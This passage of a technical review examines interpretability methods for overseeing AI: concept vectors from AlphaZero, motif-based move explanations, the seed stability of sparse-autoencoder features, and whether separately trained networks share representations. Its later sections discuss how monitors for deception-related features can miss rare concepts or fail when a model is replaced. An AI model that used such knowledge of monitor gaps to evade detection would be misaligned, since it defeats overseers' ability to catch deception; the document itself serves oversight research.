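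Schut and colleagues treat the rank as a rough proxy for the number of concepts. They argue that more varied positions can't explain the difference, because AlphaZero's games have a slightly lower rank at the input. This doesn't follow. Suppose the input records two yes-or-no facts, and the next layer copies them and adds a third number that is 1 only when both facts are true. If one player's games contain only (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another player's games also contain (1, 1), both sets have rank 2 at the input. In the next layer, the first set becomes (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), which still has rank 2, but the second set also includes (1, 1, 1) and has rank 3. The extra direction comes from a combination that didn't occur in the first player's games, though that player may understand it perfectly well.

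The rank also counts a direction with almost no variation as much as one with a lot. Comparing two collections of human games, perhaps from different eras, would show how large a difference to expect without any superhuman knowledge.

The filter for individual concepts uses the same two sets of activations. The team extracted basis directions from each set and measured how accurately the first k directions could rebuild a concept's vector. The novelty score is the squared error with the human directions minus the squared error with AlphaZero's. For example, if the vector is (0.6, 0.8) and the first direction is (1, 0) for human games and (0, 1) for AlphaZero's, the errors at k = 1 are 0.64 and 0.36, so the score is 0.28. The team kept a concept only if its score was positive for every k they tried. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that remained after the teaching stage, leaving fewer than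 2% of the original vectors.

Passing this filter is weak evidence of novelty. The team found the vectors by analysing AlphaZero's games, so we would expect them to be easier to rebuild from those games even if they represented familiar ideas.

### Teaching four grandmasters

The preprint names the four participants as Vladimir Kramnik, Gukesh Dommaraju, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. They worked at home, in three phases. In phase 1, they spent two hours on four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. In phase 2, they spent an hour studying AlphaZero's calculations for the same puzzles. In phase 3, they spent two hours on new puzzles from the same concepts. Each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles, counting the repeats in phase 2, and the puzzles weren't labelled by concept. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, unless the player's notes gave incorrect reasoning for it.

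| Grandmaster | Phase 1 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

The preprint gives the fourth player's final score as 44%, which corresponds to 7 of 16. Neither version reports a total, but the counts in the journal version add up to 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before the lesson and 24 of 51 (47%) after it.

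Of the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That standard error is too small for these counts, because it would be about 0.32 even if the rises and falls were as even in size as possible. At that value, the gain would still be statistically significant, but much less decisively. A cruder test based only on whether each score rose or fell gives a p-value of 0.11, meaning that chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as eight to two about one time in nine.

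Even if the improvement is real, the concepts may not have caused it. There was no control group, so the grandmasters may have improved because they got used to the puzzles. An hour with AlphaZero's calculations may also have taught them to look for surprising moves in general. The researchers acknowledge the second possibility, though they think top players are less susceptible to it because they already look for such moves. People can learn from a program's play without a list of concepts. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues that found human Go players had improved thanks to the creative moves of superhuman programs. A control group could have studied AlphaZero's calculations for random positions, much as some of the student networks did.

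The two scores also come from different puzzles. The team assigned puzzles to phases at random, which prevents systematic bias, but each phase had only four puzzles per concept, so one or two easy ones could raise the later score enough to look like learning.

Matching AlphaZero's move doesn't always mean playing well. In one position, AlphaZero forced a draw with a pawn move that a grandmaster called "practically definitely a wrong move", because other moves would have kept some winning chances at no risk. AlphaZero assumes a perfect opponent, so its choice didn't take those chances into account. The researchers didn't limit their selection to positions where AlphaZero's move was clearly better than the alternatives, because this would have left mostly tactical puzzles. They could have graded the players' moves with a strong engine to distinguish better play from imitation of AlphaZero.

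An overseer may still value imitation, because imitating the system means predicting what it will do. But even after the lesson, the best of the four players missed AlphaZero's move in five of 12 puzzles. The players may have learned more than their scores show, because in phase 3 they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another.

Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, which seems fair. Lomasov and colleagues point out that it covered only standard chess, so nobody knows whether the concepts would help in a variant such as Chess960.

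### A concept learned and a concept missed

On one concept, a grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as a mixture of improving one's own pieces, restricting the opponent's and exploiting small weaknesses. In one phase 1 puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero instead moved it to g5, to provoke a pawn attack before retreating to e3. The bishop ends up on the same square, but Black's pawn is now on h6, where it weakens the king's position. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, nominally nine points for six, and stand better, but would be losing if the pawn hadn't moved to h6.

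In phase 3, the same player found a bishop move that ties a black rook to the defence of a pawn, and another that prevents White from advancing a pawn. The researchers suggest that the player may have learned the concept, but concede that it isn't obvious what the examples have in common. Strong players know both ideas from other positions, so a grandmaster might have found either move without the lesson.

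Another concept involves playing for space while behind in material. Before the lesson, a grandmaster solving one of the concept's puzzles found AlphaZero's kingside pawn advance but missed the quiet queen move that follows it. In a puzzle after the lesson, the same player considered AlphaZero's move, an advance of the a-pawn, but rejected it because Black could defend the extra material by moving a rook to c5. In AlphaZero's analysis, the rook is badly placed there, and White keeps advancing the pawn to weaken Black's pawn structure. The researchers conclude that the player hadn't learned the concept and may have needed more examples.

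The player already knew that space can compensate for material, and had acted on it before the lesson. AlphaZero differed by giving space more weight in a particular position. Schut and colleagues think many of the concepts they found are similar, in that they combine familiar ideas or apply them where human principles advise against it. The lesson may have failed because four examples are too few to show when an exception applies.

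No one could give the players a written rule either, because the method produces only a vector and a set of positions. The descriptions above are the researchers' interpretations. They tried to clarify each concept by linking it to others that tend to occur in the same positions. The concept with the bishop move had strong links to "space" and "recapture". But the full graph contains 180,609 links between 791 concepts, an average of 228 from each, so the two strongest give only a vague idea of what a concept means. A grandmaster who has learned a concept from examples may play the right move but be unable to explain the concept so that others can check it.

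### A related experiment on Leela

Other researchers can't repeat the study directly because AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary, so Leela is the obvious substitute. The closest attempt seems to be *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024). Like the original study, it contrasted the search's chosen lines with worse ones, but it decomposed Leela's activations with a sparse autoencoder. A training penalty pushed one group of features to take the same values in both lines and another group to be active in only one.

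Some of the features seemed meaningful, such as one for threats by a rook, but Poupart selected these examples by hand. A probe that used all the features could barely distinguish the chosen lines from the worse ones. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.58, and guessing would give about 0.5. Poupart didn't try to teach the features to another network or to people, so it is still unknown whether the teaching results of Schut and colleagues would hold for Leela.

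### Putting concepts into words

Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, start from statements instead of activations. They ask language models to explain in terms of motifs why one move is better than another. A motif is a short Python function that tests whether a statement about a position is true, such as "the player to move is ahead in material".

To test the motifs, Press and Golubev took 100 positions from master games and used Stockfish to generate continuations after the best move and after a weaker one. A good motif should be true in positions that preserve the best move's advantage and false in positions that follow the weaker move. The language model sees four examples of each kind, and the researchers test its motifs on eight new examples of each, plus eight "nearby negatives", where play begins with the best move but a later mistake loses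 the advantage. A motif's generalisation score is its lowest accuracy across the three groups. In one case, "Black has a pawn on d6" separated the good positions from the bad ones but was also true in a nearby negative, so the pawn wasn't what gave White the advantage.

Eight language models averaged only 7.9% when they explained the moves directly. Press and Golubev's method, BinProp, has each model build a library of general motifs first. The model proposes a motif, and a program measures how often it is true in 100,000 winning positions and 100,000 losing ones. Being ahead in material, for example, is true in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones, a gap of 56 points. The program keeps a motif if the gap is more than one point and the motif doesn't largely duplicate a better one. The program then gives the model feedback, and the process repeats 100 times. To explain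 a particular move, BinProp selects motifs that have a large gap and fit the example positions.

BinProp raised the average score to 23.5%. Claude Fable 5 had the best result, rising from 3.1% to 29.6%. BinProp also improved all eight models' scores in Go and shogi. In draughts it improved seven, but Fable 5's score fell from 35.5% to 24.1%. It isn't clear which parts of the method matter. In shorter runs, three of the four models tested did better when they proposed motifs without getting feedback or seeing earlier proposals.

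The scores are also less impressive than they look. Each score is the lowest of a motif's accuracies on three groups of positions, so a function that returned True or False at random would get roughly half of each group right and score about 35% on average. Real motifs can do worse because they tend to return the same value for similar positions. A motif that is true in every good position and every nearby negative scores zero. Some of BinProp's gain could therefore come from motifs whose values change more easily between similar positions, even if those motifs don't reflect a better understanding of chess.

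Some evidence suggests that the score measures more than this. When Press and Golubev used sets of motifs to judge which of two continuations was better, judgments from higher-scoring sets agreed with Stockfish more often (correlation 0.66). In a separate comparison, 15 titled chess players preferred BinProp's explanations to the direct ones in 59.9% of 232 choices, but the 95% confidence interval (48.5% to 70.9%) includes 50%, so they may have had no real preference.

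A motif that passes the test may still not be the engine's reason for a move. Press and Golubev say that they measure whether motifs distinguish good positions from bad ones, not whether they match the engine's internal reasoning. BinProp can explain a move in terms that a person can read and check, but it doesn't examine the engine's activations. The vectors of Schut and colleagues do come from AlphaZero's own activations, but nobody can say exactly what they mean.

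An earlier method, Concept-Guided Chess Commentary, uses probes to read 21 concepts from the activations of Leela's network, then has a language model write a commentary based on the five most relevant. When Press and Golubev tested it with Fable 5, it scored 5.1%, not much better than the model's direct explanations. In one position, the commentary was about a centralised knight, while BinProp's explanation combined material, king safety and attacking pressure. Better probes might improve the score, but the method can describe only concepts that people have already defined.

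## Repeated runs: whether automatic methods find the same features twice

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) might find concepts that nobody thought to look for, but a researcher still has to study what each feature responds to and name it. This work is much less useful if another training run would have produced different features. To check, researchers keep the network and the data fixed, retrain the SAE from a new random seed, and count how many features reappear.

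Both SAEs in this experiment receive the same activations, so any disagreement between them comes from the SAEs rather than the network. In contrast, when McGrath and colleagues repeated their probing on a second AlphaZero run, the network had changed. A feature missing from the second SAE may still correspond to something real in the network that the second SAE represents differently.

### Matching features between runs

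The features of an SAE have no fixed order, so feature 12 in one run need not correspond to feature 12 in the next. Researchers match features across runs by the cosine similarity of their directions, d·d′/(‖d‖‖d′‖), which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. The usual threshold for a match is 0.7, an angle of about 46 degrees. Two random directions in a space of 512 dimensions have an average similarity of only about 0.035, ignoring sign, so matches at 0.7 almost never happen by chance.

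The exact number is a convention. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, which compares SAEs of different sizes, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) chose 0.7 for GPT-2 after exploring the data and used 0.4 for another model.

Researchers also have to decide whether two features from one run can match the same feature in another. Suppose features A and B in the first run have similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 to feature C in the second run, and at most 0.3 to anything else. A best-match rule counts both A and B as found again. A one-to-one rule matches C only to A, so B counts as missing. In practice the two rules give nearly the same results. It matters more whether a study compares only the decoder directions, which features add to the reconstruction, or also the encoder directions, which determine when features activate. Percentages from different studies are therefore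 often not comparable.

### How many features come back

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia-160M. They counted a feature as shared only if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same feature in the other SAE, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. The two SAEs shared 42% of their features. For SAEs with about 131,000 features on the much larger Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

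More runs recovered the missing features only slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's features still appeared in no other run. Some of these had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and this description scored 0.865 at predicting when the feature was active, compared with an average of 0.72. Its partner in the second run had a similarity of only 0.10. Someone who trained only the second SAE would have had no reason to suspect the feature existed.

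Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic. They found an average similarity of about 0.80 between features paired one-to-one for TopK SAEs on a language model. The two findings could both be true. If half of the features matched perfectly and the other half had a similarity of 0.6, the average would be 0.80, but only half would pass the usual threshold.

Song and colleagues also created artificial data from 16 known directions. TopK SAEs recovered these with an average similarity of 0.97, and agreement between runs rose along with agreement with the known directions. This supports using agreement between runs as a substitute when the true directions are unknown. However, the SAEs had the correct number of features and the correct k, which nobody knows for a real network.

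Song's team found that TopK SAEs were more stable than the older kind, which penalises the sum of the coefficients, while Paulo and Belrose found the opposite. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) mention in *Ablating Archetypes* that the results may differ because the SAEs had different numbers of dead features, which never activate.

### Splitting, absorption and dictionary size

Even if every seed produced the same features, what the SAE finds would still depend on the dictionary size researchers choose. A larger dictionary can cause feature splitting, which may explain the low recall of some Leela features. Leask and colleagues cite a feature for base64, a code that writes data as letters and digits. In a larger SAE, this feature split into three, for letters, digits and encoded text.

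In feature absorption, a general feature fails to activate on some inputs that a more specific feature covers. Paulo and Belrose give the example of a feature for words starting with L, which may not activate on "lion" if the dictionary also has a feature for "lion". The specific feature can carry the information about the first letter, so activating both would waste one of the k features that can be active at once. A feature for lies could similarly fail to activate on the kinds of lie that have their own features. Absorption probably isn't the main reason that runs with different seeds learn different features, because it gets worse with longer training while the overlap between seeds increases.

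Leask and colleagues compared eight SAEs for GPT-2, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, by inserting features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Inserting a feature that had no close counterpart in the smaller SAE usually improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had been missing information. Of the 1,536 features in one SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest SAE, including one for the phrase "make sure".

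A different problem is that larger dictionaries may learn combinations of concepts instead of the individual concepts. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features can describe a blue square using two of them, "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine features can have one for every combination, so it needs only one feature, "blue square". Training rewards sparse descriptions, so it favours the combinations even though they contain no new information.

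To look for such combinations, Leask's team trained a second SAE on the directions of a large SAE's 49,152 features. The second SAE broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany and a few other things, including words that start with E. Given descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But the parts accounted for only 55% of the variation in the large SAE's directions, so many features may not break down this neatly.

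Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size gives a complete list of basic features, and they recommend trying several sizes for each task. Agreement between seeds wouldn't show that the features are basic, because every run could learn the combined feature "blue square" instead of "blue" and "square" separately.

### Reappearance across 96 runs

Comparing two runs shows whether a feature comes back, but not how often it would over many runs. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimates this rate using 96 TopK SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and k = 64. For each feature in one run, it counts how many of the other 95 runs contain a match, so a feature with matches in 76 runs has a reappearance rate of 0.8.

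The average rate was about 0.75. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they came back in at least 95% of the runs, and 10% were unstable, meaning they came back in at most 5%. The remaining 38% were in between.

Reconstruction depends mostly on the stable features. They are active on 0.44% of tokens on average, compared with 0.18% for unstable ones, and they more often reach high values. To allow for this, Gerasimov's team removed four unstable features for every stable one. Removing the stable features still damaged the reconstruction far more, and it worsened the language model's predictions more when the researchers fed the reconstruction back into it. This makes sense because a direction that greatly reduces reconstruction error will get a feature in nearly every run. If a direction makes little difference, many alternatives are almost as good, and the starting point can determine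 which one a run learns.

Unstable features also tend to have more superficial meanings. Their automatic descriptions mentioned substrings 38.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% for stable features. The word "phrase" appeared in 4.1% of descriptions of unstable features and 32.0% of descriptions of stable ones.

Unstable features may still be important to an overseer. A feature that activates only when a model plans to deceive someone might be active on one token in a million. Learning it would then barely reduce the SAE's average reconstruction error, however important the feature was, so training could easily miss it in some runs.

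### A shared subspace with different axes

Unstable features aren't simply noise, because features that differ between runs can still span the same space. Suppose one run has three features along the axes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another has features along (2/3, −1/3, 2/3), (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) and (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3). The second set is a rotation of the first, so both span the same three-dimensional space. But no feature in one set has a similarity above 0.67 with any feature in the other, so none match at a threshold of 0.7.

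Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of this in GPT-2. They rebuilt the unstable features of other runs from the main directions of variation among one run's unstable features. This worked almost as well as using the other runs' own main directions. A classifier trained to recognise unstable features in one run did about as well on another.

They then tested the explanation on artificial data in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the true directions were unrelated, and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs found the 80 in nearly every run, but features for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Crowding many directions into a small space is enough to cause instability, although they acknowledge that real unstable features may have other causes.

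The shared subspace in GPT-2 is also much less specific than a plane. By the researchers' measure, the unstable features of one run effectively fill 59–65% of the 768 available dimensions, or roughly 450 to 500, while stable features fill about 80%.

### Sparsity and training length

The kind of SAE makes a large difference to stability. The table gives some of Gerasimov and colleagues' results for GPT-2, all from SAEs with 16,384 features. The first row shows the older kind of SAE. JumpReLU SAEs give each feature its own activation threshold.

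| SAE | Active features per token | Variation explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

These results agree with Paulo and Belrose's on the older kind, which is the most stable but reconstructs the activations less accurately. However, accuracy and stability don't always conflict. JumpReLU explains as much variation as the last TopK version and has about a third as many unstable features, though it uses more features per token.

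Among TopK SAEs, stability falls as k rises. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found a much steeper fall on the smaller Pythia-70M. They trained three seeds for each value of k and called a feature stable if it had a match in both other runs. After a billion tokens of training, 64% of features were stable at k = 64, 56% at k = 128 and only 3% at k = 256.

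Much of that collapse comes from features that had almost stopped activating. At k = 256, only 21% of features were active often enough to analyse. But even among these, just 16% were stable. A likely reason is that two descriptions that each use 256 features can together involve 512 directions, as many as the layer has dimensions, so sparsity does very little to rule out alternative descriptions.

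Longer training increases the share of stable features, but only up to a point. Among the features that Lim's team could label as clearly stable or unstable, the stable share rose from 15% after 50 million tokens to 76% after a billion. In Gerasimov's GPT-2 experiments, the unstable share levelled off at about 8%, even with ten billion tokens.

Good reconstruction doesn't show that an SAE has been trained for long enough. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. On the language model Gemma 2 2B, an SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed nearly as well as the reference, but only 2% of its features had a strict match there. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. The experiment varied the amount of data rather than only the seed, but it shows that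 an SAE can reconstruct well even when few of its features match those of another SAE.

Lim and colleagues also found a way to identify stable features that takes less compute. Six statistics from a single run predicted which features would reappear in other runs, with an AUROC of 0.87. The best single predictor was how closely a feature's nearest neighbours in the dictionary resemble it, at 0.82, while how often a feature activates was a weak one, at 0.61. Features with more similar neighbours were more likely to reappear, the opposite of what the team expected. The predictor also worked on larger Pythia models. On GPT-2 it did worse than chance, at 0.41, until the team rescaled the statistics for that model, which raised the score to 0.77.

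### Whether matched features do the same thing

Two features can have similar directions and still activate on different inputs. Lim's team found that this is rare among stable features. At k = 64 and k = 128, the activations of matched features had a median correlation of 0.90.

The results are less encouraging when the comparison includes every active feature. Nelson and colleagues, whose theorem showed that the same dictionary can allow different codes, compared two standard TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M with k = 40. Matched directions had an average similarity of 0.81, but on a typical input only about 23 of the 40 active features in one SAE had their partners active in the other. An explanation of the network's behaviour that listed the active features on that input would therefore differ substantially between the two SAEs.

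*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested whether removing matched features from different runs has the same effect on a network. The networks, DINOv2 and SigLIP, process images, so the results may not carry over to language models. Li removed a feature, separately removed its match from another run, and compared the two changes in the network's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change.

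In three settings, 12%, 41% and 70% of matched pairs passed. None passed when the second SAE had random directions. The 12% came from SAEs that used an average of 552 features per image patch, and the 70% from SAEs that used 76. This fits the finding that less sparse SAEs are less stable, though the settings also differed in other ways.

Li also compared what the two features add to the activation at the layer where the SAE operates. The relative squared error there is

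1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the similarity of the directions, ρ is the similarity of the activations across inputs, and r is the strength of the second feature relative to the first. Suppose the features activate on exactly the same inputs with equal strength, so ρ = r = 1, but their directions only just reach the usual threshold of 0.7. The error is 2 − 1.4 = 0.6, far above the limit of 0.25. No choice of r brings it below 0.51. This calculation correctly predicted the result at the network's output for about 99% of pairs. A similarity of 0.7 is therefore enough to show that two features are related, but not to treat them as interchangeable in an intervention.

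Li tested whether a weighted combination of all the second SAE's features could replace a missing feature, as might work if the second SAE had split it. The number of passes rose only slightly, from 304 to 345 out of 2,560 in the worst setting and from 1,790 to 1,852 in the best. Splitting therefore explains few of the failures.

### Features from an untrained network

Features can also look meaningful when the network has learned nothing. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, and automatic descriptions of the resulting features could still score highly. They cite a 2025 study by Heap and colleagues with a similar finding. This is probably because a random network's activations still depend on the words it receives, so a feature can respond reliably to a particular word. Such a feature can be described accurately even though it reflects patterns in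 the text rather than anything the network learned in training.

Stability did distinguish the two networks. A large share of the trained GPT-2's features were stable over a wide range of matching thresholds, while the stable share collapsed in the random copy. This is a good reason to check stability as well as descriptions. But a stable feature isn't necessarily interesting, since many stable features in the trained network also respond to a single word.

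### Attempts to make features more stable

Archetypal SAEs, a remedy that Fel and colleagues proposed in 2025, achieve agreement between runs largely by giving every run the same starting point. The method requires each dictionary item to be close to a weighted average of typical activations. Brzozowski and Chung point out that it calculates these activations once and uses them as the starting dictionary in every run. Two runs therefore agree perfectly before training begins, and agreement at the end may just mean that they haven't moved far apart.

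They tested this by giving standard SAEs the same starting dictionary. In the table, distance is 1 minus the average similarity of matched features, so lower values mean more agreement. R² measures how well the SAE reconstructs the activations.

| SAE | Distance, Pythia-160M | R², Pythia-160M | Distance, DINOv2 | R², DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, random start | 0.200 | 0.937 | 0.433 | 0.573 |
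| Archetypal, shared start | 0.170 | 0.758 | 0.243 | 0.542 |
| Standard, shared start | 0.112 | 0.914 | 0.068 | 0.570 |

Standard SAEs that shared a start agreed with each other more than archetypal SAEs did, and their reconstruction was better. When Brzozowski and Chung instead gave archetypal SAEs random starts, those runs converged more slowly than runs of standard SAEs. After 50 million tokens, the archetypal runs were about 0.35 apart (by a slightly different measure), compared with 0.17 for standard SAEs.

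They also found a problem with how the original code measured similarity. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but adding an offset of (3, 3) to both gives (4, 3) and (3, 4), which have a cosine similarity of 0.96. Language model activations often share such an offset, and unless researchers subtract it, unrelated dictionary items can look alike. The criticism is convincing for the cases tested, but they covered only one layer of a small language model and a set of rabbit pictures, and nobody tried to find better settings for the archetypal method.

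A simpler remedy penalises large weights in the SAE. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) tested this on Pythia-70M with three seeds. The share of live features with a strict match rose from under 2% to about 35%, but at k = 40 the number of live features fell from 16,384 to 1,699. The number of shared features therefore rose from at most about 330 to about 600, so much of the improvement came from removing features that didn't match.

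The match rate without the penalty was also unusually low. Fewer than 10% of features had a decoder match above 0.7, while Lim and colleagues found that 64% matched in both other runs on the same layer of the same network. Lim's dictionary was half the size, and other training choices may have differed. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty mainly selects a suitable dictionary size, but they didn't compare the SAE trained with it to an ordinary SAE of about 1,700 features.

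The penalty also seemed to make features more useful for steering. Adding a feature's direction changed the text in the expected way in 13.0% of attempts, compared with 6.3% without the penalty. However, these rates include only features with a valid automatic description. All 300 sampled features had one without the penalty, but only 185 of 300 did with it. Counting the other 115 as failures would lower the success rate with the penalty to 8.0%.

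Nelson and colleagues designed their identifiable SAEs to meet the conditions of their theorem more closely. One change lets features take negative values, so a direction and its opposite no longer need separate features. On Pythia-160M, this change alone raised the number of active features shared between runs from about 23 of 40 to about 31. Adding the penalty from the theorem lowered that number to about 28, but the penalty helped on DINOv2. Both versions reconstructed the activations slightly less accurately than the standard SAE.

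A more powerful encoder gave nearly perfect agreement between runs on artificial data and the best reconstruction on both real networks. But on real activations, its runs agreed with each other less than the standard SAE's did. The researchers think the remaining obstacle is optimisation, in that training settles on different solutions even though the encoder could represent a common one.

With pooling, no single run has to find every feature. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the features from several runs, removed duplicates and built a new SAE from the 16,384 that recurred most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed GPT-2's activations almost as well as a standard SAE and did about as well on a set of practical tests. The proportion of unstable features fell as the pool grew, and a modest number of runs was enough. The main drawback is having to train those runs. Pooling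 seems the most promising remedy so far, but because it selects for features that recur, it could discard the rare ones that an overseer cares about most.

### What an overseer can rely on

An overseer can use a single feature as an alarm even if no other run would find it, by keeping one SAE fixed and testing the feature on labelled examples. Stability becomes important when the overseer replaces the SAE, because a feature's name and test results carry over only if the new SAE has a close match. The matched features should activate on the same inputs, and if the overseer uses them for interventions, removing either one should also have the same effect.

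Monitoring a group of related features offers some protection against splitting and absorption. If an overseer raises an alarm whenever any feature related to lying is active, a specific kind of lie that the general feature misses may still trigger one of the others. However, each extra feature can add false alarms, and the overseer can't assume that the group is complete. Many features appeared in only one of nine runs, so the absence of a deception feature from one dictionary is very weak evidence that the network has no such concept.

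The subspace of unstable features is more reproducible than the features themselves, but an overseer can't read a concept from it. The subspace has several hundred dimensions and can hold many concepts, and the SAE doesn't determine which direction corresponds to which concept. An overseer with labelled examples of a concept could train a probe inside the subspace. If nobody can label the concept, knowing the subspace only narrows the search for its direction.

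## Comparisons between networks: whether different models learn the same concepts

A new sparse autoencoder can be trained on the same network as the old one, but when a company replaces its language model, the activations change too. A monitor built for the old model may then produce meaningless output. How much of the earlier work researchers can reuse depends on whether separately trained networks learn the same concepts and whether researchers can find the matching directions.

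### Ways to compare two networks

The oldest approach is to run the same inputs through two networks and look for pairs of individual neurons that respond alike. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) mentions matching methods that Li and colleagues proposed in 2016, in work on "convergent learning", and the "Rosetta neurons" that Dravid and colleagues found in several vision models in 2023. Such neurons may be exceptions. When Gurnee and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-2 models trained from different seeds, only 1–5% of neurons had consistent counterparts. But a low match rate doesn't show that the concepts differ, because one network's activations may be a rotated copy of the other's.

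Model stitching compares two networks by learning a map between their layers. Researchers take the output of one network's early layers, apply a linear map and a constant shift, and feed the result into the later layers of the other. If the combined network performs well, the two layers count as compatible. Lenc and Vedaldi found in 2015 that the early layers of image networks were more interchangeable than the later ones. Stitching can miss any concept that the test task doesn't need, because losing it wouldn't hurt performance.

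Similarity scores don't need a learned map. Researchers run n shared inputs through both networks and make an n × n table for each, showing how similar every pair of inputs is in that network. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) correlates the two tables. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses tables K and L of dot products, after centring, and computes

CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)

where ⟨K, L⟩ multiplies the tables entry by entry and adds the results. The score is 1 if the tables are the same up to scale. A third measure, neighbour overlap, checks only whether each input has the same nearest neighbours in both networks.

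All these scores can mislead an overseer. Suppose two networks store the same two numbers, but the second multiplies one of them by 10. Any linear probe on one network has an exact equivalent on the other, but the distances between inputs are very different, so the similarity scores may be low. The scores can also be too high, because a concept that appears in one input in a million barely affects the tables. Two networks could score close to 1 even if only one of them represents that concept.

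Researchers can also train one sparse autoencoder on both networks. Each feature has a single activation but two directions, one for each network, and it counts as shared if both directions contribute to the reconstruction. This method can find correspondences that nobody thought to look for, but it has the same problems as other sparse autoencoders, including features that change with the random seed.

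### The Platonic representation hypothesis

The best-known claim about convergence is in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that networks trained on different data, even some on images and others on text, are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows of real objects on a cave wall. In this analogy, images and captions are the shadows, and the networks learn to represent the world that produced them.

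They give three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few tasks, larger networks are better at finding the best representation, and training tends to favour simple solutions. The first reason fits a result from Méloux and colleagues, who found that training logic-gate networks on several tasks at once left fewer valid interpretations.

Huh and colleagues also prove that image and caption networks converge under idealised conditions. The proof covers networks that learn by predicting which observations occur close together. At the optimum, the similarity such a network assigns to two observations is, up to an additive constant, the logarithm of how many times more often they occur together than chance would predict. If dogs and leashes appear together four times as often as chance would predict, their similarity is ln 4 ≈ 1.39 plus the constant.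 If every event produces exactly one image and one caption, and no two events share either, these frequencies are the same for images and captions, so a network trained on images learns the same similarities as one trained on captions.

Real images and captions don't correspond so exactly. Huh and colleagues point out that the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech" is hard to express in a picture. They also restrict their argument to systems that perform well on many tasks, since a specialised system may find shortcuts. The hypothesis therefore predicts little about chess networks. The similar probing results from AlphaZero's second training run came from repeating the same training on the same game.

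Huh and colleagues tested the hypothesis by measuring neighbour overlap on 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. For each image, they found the ten nearest images according to a vision model and the ten captions nearest to its caption according to a language model, then counted how many image-caption pairs appeared in both lists. Two shared pairs out of ten give a score of 0.2, and chance gives about 0.01. Better language models overlapped more with vision models. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were more similar to each other. But the highest score between vision and language models was only 0.16, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between this and a perfect score of 1 is noise or a real difference.

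Some critics object to the interpretation rather than the measurements. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that a statistical model of reality, as Huh and colleagues describe it, isn't a representation, so representations can't converge to it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some of the alignment may reflect spurious correlations. An overseer can mostly ignore the first objection, because a probe can transfer between models regardless of what their shared structure is. The second is more relevant to oversight. If two models agree because they learned from similar text, they may also share its errors, and a probe that confuses "false" with "widely disputed" could still transfer between them.

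### What corrected measures leave standing

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that larger networks can look more alike for reasons unrelated to what they learn. Even on random, unrelated activations, CKA rises with the number of entries per activation relative to the number of inputs. Researchers also usually report the highest score over all pairs of layers, which gives deeper networks more chances of a high score because they have more pairs.

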